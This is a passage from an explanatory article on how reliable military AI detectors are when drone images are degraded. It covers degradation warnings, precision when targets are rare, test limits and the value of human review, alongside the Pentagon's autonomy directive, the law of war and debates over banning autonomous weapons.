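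The researchers tested the method on everyday civilian photographs with simulated damage. The table gives the percentage chance that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing would give 50.

| Warning signal | Mildest damage | Strongest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold, on four detectors | 83.9–88.6 | 96.0–97.1 |
| Best image-quality software | 73.6 | 85.7 |
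| Best result from detector confidence | 52.9 | 77.7 |

Confidence was almost useless as a sign of mild damage. The manifold also worked without retraining on VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, scoring 83.7 for the mildest damage and 96.8 for the strongest. It did worse on civilian roads in real heavy rain, snow and fog, scoring between 64 and 91. Adding simulated weather to its training raised these scores to between 72 and 97.

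A large distance from the reference means that the image is unusual, but the detections may still be correct. Becker and colleagues call the distance a warning signal and acknowledge that a detector may succeed on some degraded images and fail on some clean ones. Their comparison of distance with the detector's confidence is also a little unfair, because confidence is meant to judge objects and the main test measured how well each signal separated clean images from degraded ones, not how well it predicted missed objects.

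The method is designed to be unaffected by what a scene contains, so it would probably not give a warning for a sharp picture of missiles from an unfamiliar angle, or for a sharp thermal picture of a vehicle as warm as the ground. The software also checks each frame separately. If 1 per cent of clean frames trigger a warning, video at 30 frames per second will produce a false warning about every three seconds, unless the software requires several flagged frames in a row. A new camera may need a new threshold. Even so, a warning could prompt the drone to take another picture, or the software to switch from a clear-weather detector to one trained on fog.

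### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false boxes when targets are rare. Suppose a drone's survey yields 10,000 image tiles, and 20 of them contain one vehicle each:

| | Good images | Poor images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Empty tiles with a false alarm | 0.5% | 2% |
| Vehicles found | 18 | 10 |
| Vehicles missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 200 |
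| Precision | 26% | 5% |

In good images, about one box in four marks a real vehicle. In poor images, it is one in 21. The general formula is:

precision = *r π* / [*r π* + *f* (1 − *π*)]

Here *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate on empty tiles and *π* the share of tiles that contain a vehicle, which is 0.002 in this survey. If half the tiles contained vehicles, the same detector would have 99 per cent precision in good images and 96 per cent in poor ones. A developer could truthfully report 96 per cent from such a test set, but a soldier searching nearly empty countryside with poor images would find that 95 boxes in 100 were false. To reach 90 per cent precision in this survey's good images, the detector could mark only about one empty tile in 5,000.

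Whether 5 per cent is good enough depends on what a box leads to. Suppose a box has a probability *p* of being real, a mistaken response costs *F* and ignoring a real vehicle costs *M*. Responding makes sense when *p M* is greater than (1 − *p*) *F*, or:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a vehicle is 50 times as bad as wasting a second look, a second look is worthwhile when the chance that a box contains a vehicle is above about 2 per cent, so even boxes from poor images qualify. If a mistaken attack is 20 times as bad as a missed vehicle, the threshold for attacking is 95 per cent, and boxes from both kinds of image fall well short. These ratios are invented, and the law of war doesn't allow a commander to decide whether to attack by such a calculation alone.

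### Operating limits

All these rates hold only for conditions like those in the test that produced them. A developer can state the limits of that test and list a way to check each one in flight. For the reconnaissance drone, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Tested limits | Check in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Light | At least 1,000 electrons per background pixel | Exposure time and gain |
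| Range | Vehicle at least 20 pixels long | Distance and zoom |
| Weather | At least 40% of contrast left | Contrast of a landmark at a known distance |
| Viewing angle | 20 to 50 degrees below the horizon | Angle of the camera mount |
| Sensor | One camera model, fog mode off | Camera settings |

The vehicle in the hazy dusk frame is 40 pixels long, which is within the range limit. But the background supplies only 100 electrons per pixel and the haze leaves 13.5 per cent of the contrast, so the software should warn the operator that its error rates no longer apply. A similar check on viewing angle would have exposed the problem with the Air Force program before anyone relied on its 90 per cent confidence.

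No instrument on the drone can measure some conditions, such as whether the enemy has hung a new kind of netting over its vehicles. Limits can also mislead if testers vary only one condition at a time. By the earlier noise formula, a hull pixel differs from the trees by 3.1 times the noise with 1,000 electrons in clear air, and by 4 times the noise at noon with 40 per cent of the contrast. With 1,000 electrons and 40 per cent of the contrast together, the difference is only 1.2 times the noise. A frame can therefore satisfy every limit and still be much harder than any test image, unless the testers also tried the worst permitted combination.

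Such tests need many images. With 100 vehicles in a given condition, a measured recall of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six points. Showing that false alarms are rare takes even more images. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent empty tiles, the true rate is below 3/*n* with about 95 per cent confidence. To show that it falsely marks fewer than one empty tile in 5,000, testers need about 15,000 empty tiles without an error. Tiles from the same flight resemble each other, so the number needed in practice is higher, and testers have to repeat the whole test for haze, dusk and other conditions.

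### What a human reviewer adds

Armed forces usually answer doubts about a detector by pointing to the person who checks its output. How much that check helps depends on what the person can see. In the survey example, suppose a reviewer examines every box:

| What the reviewer sees | Real boxes kept | False boxes rejected | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same good image | 90% | 90% | 76% |
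| The same poor image | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| The poor image and a clear thermal view | 90% | 99% | 82% |

The reviewer's percentages are invented, but a poor image is likely to hamper the person as well as the detector. A second look at the same picture has some value, since people did better than older networks on noisy and blurred photographs, but it does little good when a boulder looks like a vehicle to both. A thermal view, a closer pass or a report from a soldier on the ground gives the reviewer something to check the box against. The reviewer cannot recover the ten vehicles that the detector missed in poor images in any of the three cases, unless somebody also searches the tiles without boxes.

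A reviewer also needs a rough idea of what the right answer looks like. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, argued for narrow uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should be. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants service members to know a system's limits and not defer to it by default, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A reviewer who has seen a score of 0.90 may hesitate to reject the detection, so a system could ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the score.

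Time limits how much checking reviewers can do. At ten seconds per box, the good images in the survey take about 11 minutes to review and the poor ones 35, although the poor ones contain fewer correct detections. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days of the war with Iran average about one every four minutes. Many people shared that work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay that blames targeting failures on the pursuit of speed, describes an Air Force ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a hundred reviewers dividing the targets among them would have six minutes for each.

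Human review can also fail when the image is good. On 28 February 2026, bombs hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US investigators considered American forces likely to be responsible. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for such errors, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, traced the strike to failures in target databases, including a missed note that the building was a school. It also cited a warning in the Wall Street Journal that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. None of this is evidence that image recognition failed, but it shows that human approval does little to protect civilians when the reviewer doesn't have the decisive fact.

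In Ukraine, every drone company interviewed for the Air Force Times article left the final strike decision to a human operator. One manufacturer said this was to protect civilians. But when software flies the last 500 metres, the operator decides from the image at the start of that stretch, when the target appears smallest.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous ones engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software that cues targets for an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone with a detector isn't covered in its own right, even if its detections later lead to an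 attack.

Developers must test both kinds of weapon realistically and show that they work as expected in realistic operational environments, against enemies who adapt. Several other provisions bear on poor images:

- Tests must confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements".
- Tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.
- Programmes must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.
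- A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its intended limits must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Commanders must use weapons in a manner consistent with their design and testing.

The directive sets no minimum recall or precision and doesn't name haze, darkness or blocked views as test conditions. A weapon whose design requirements mention only clear weather could meet the robustness rule without any test in fog, though the requirement for realistic conditions should prevent that if fog is likely where the weapon will operate. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. When the current text came out, Breaking Defense reported that the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

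The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September, and says the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. No updated directive appears to have become public since the deadline, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive adopts that definition, testing a detector only in the weather it was designed for would not be enough.

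Rules also depend on people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the audit covered the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, not Directive 3000.09. Still, without such monitoring, nobody may notice that a detector is being used in conditions it was not tested in.

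### Distinction and precaution

The law of war binds the people who plan and carry out an attack, whatever software they use. Under the rule of distinction, they may attack only military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of precaution, as worded in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires them to treat that person as one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that distinction and feasible precautions are binding.

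A detector's label covers only part of what the principle of distinction requires. The label "person" fits both a soldier and a farmer, and even a correct "tank" doesn't show whether the crew is surrendering. In the hazy dusk frame, even perfect software would confuse the two vehicle types 43 per cent of the time. If one type belongs to the enemy and the other to an aid convoy, the image alone can't justify an attack, however high the detector's score.

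Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances. If a crew has time to verify the target by flying closer or switching on a thermal camera, the duty of precaution is a strong reason to do so. A gun crew with a few seconds before a drone hits its vehicle has fewer options, and the law sets no minimum percentage of confidence for either case.

### How tightly to restrict use

Pentagon leaders currently favour fielding systems early and correcting them quickly. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which two officials wrote that competitions, exercises and "combat performance will determine which systems scale". ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo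 also allows interim approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable.

Supporters of fielding these systems early and retraining them later argue that no test can anticipate every battlefield and that soldiers die while they wait for equipment. They add that retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy, as it did in moderate simulated fog, and that a person approving each strike can keep early errors from becoming wrongful attacks. The argument is strongest for counter-drone guns and weakest where the person approving the strike has only the same poor image. Retraining also has to wait for failures that show it is needed, and operators may not notice a failure when the system misses an object and displays nothing.

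The alternative is to use each system only in conditions where it has passed tests, as the directive's rule for commanders implies. Soldiers then have measured error rates that apply to the conditions they face. But the enemy may well choose to move in fog or darkness because the detectors aren't approved for those conditions. A commander might argue that a detector can still point out places for people to examine in untested conditions, as long as its detections don't count as grounds for attack.

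Others want international law to rule out some uses. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants limits on what other autonomous weapons can target, and on where and for how long they can be used. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, seeks a treaty that would prohibit machines from targeting people and require meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. Neither proposal would forbid software that only suggests targets to a person who makes a real decision.

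Poor images strengthen the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons, because a seeker that performs well at noon may attack the wrong object in haze. Better sensors or reliable checks on operating limits could reduce that concern, but they would not answer the objection to targeting people, which rests on the view that a machine should not make the decision to kill, even if it makes fewer errors than a soldier. Opponents of a ban reply that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and that accurate weapons could spare civilians. The NSPM-11 memorandum similarly claims that AI in general can enable precise operations with less harm to civilians.

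Any treaty would first have to define what it covers, and "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, according to Just Security. A drone that tracks a patch of pixels after its pilot has chosen the target is semi-autonomous under the US directive. If the tracker loses the target vehicle in smoke and locks on to a different one, the drone may strike a vehicle that no person selected.
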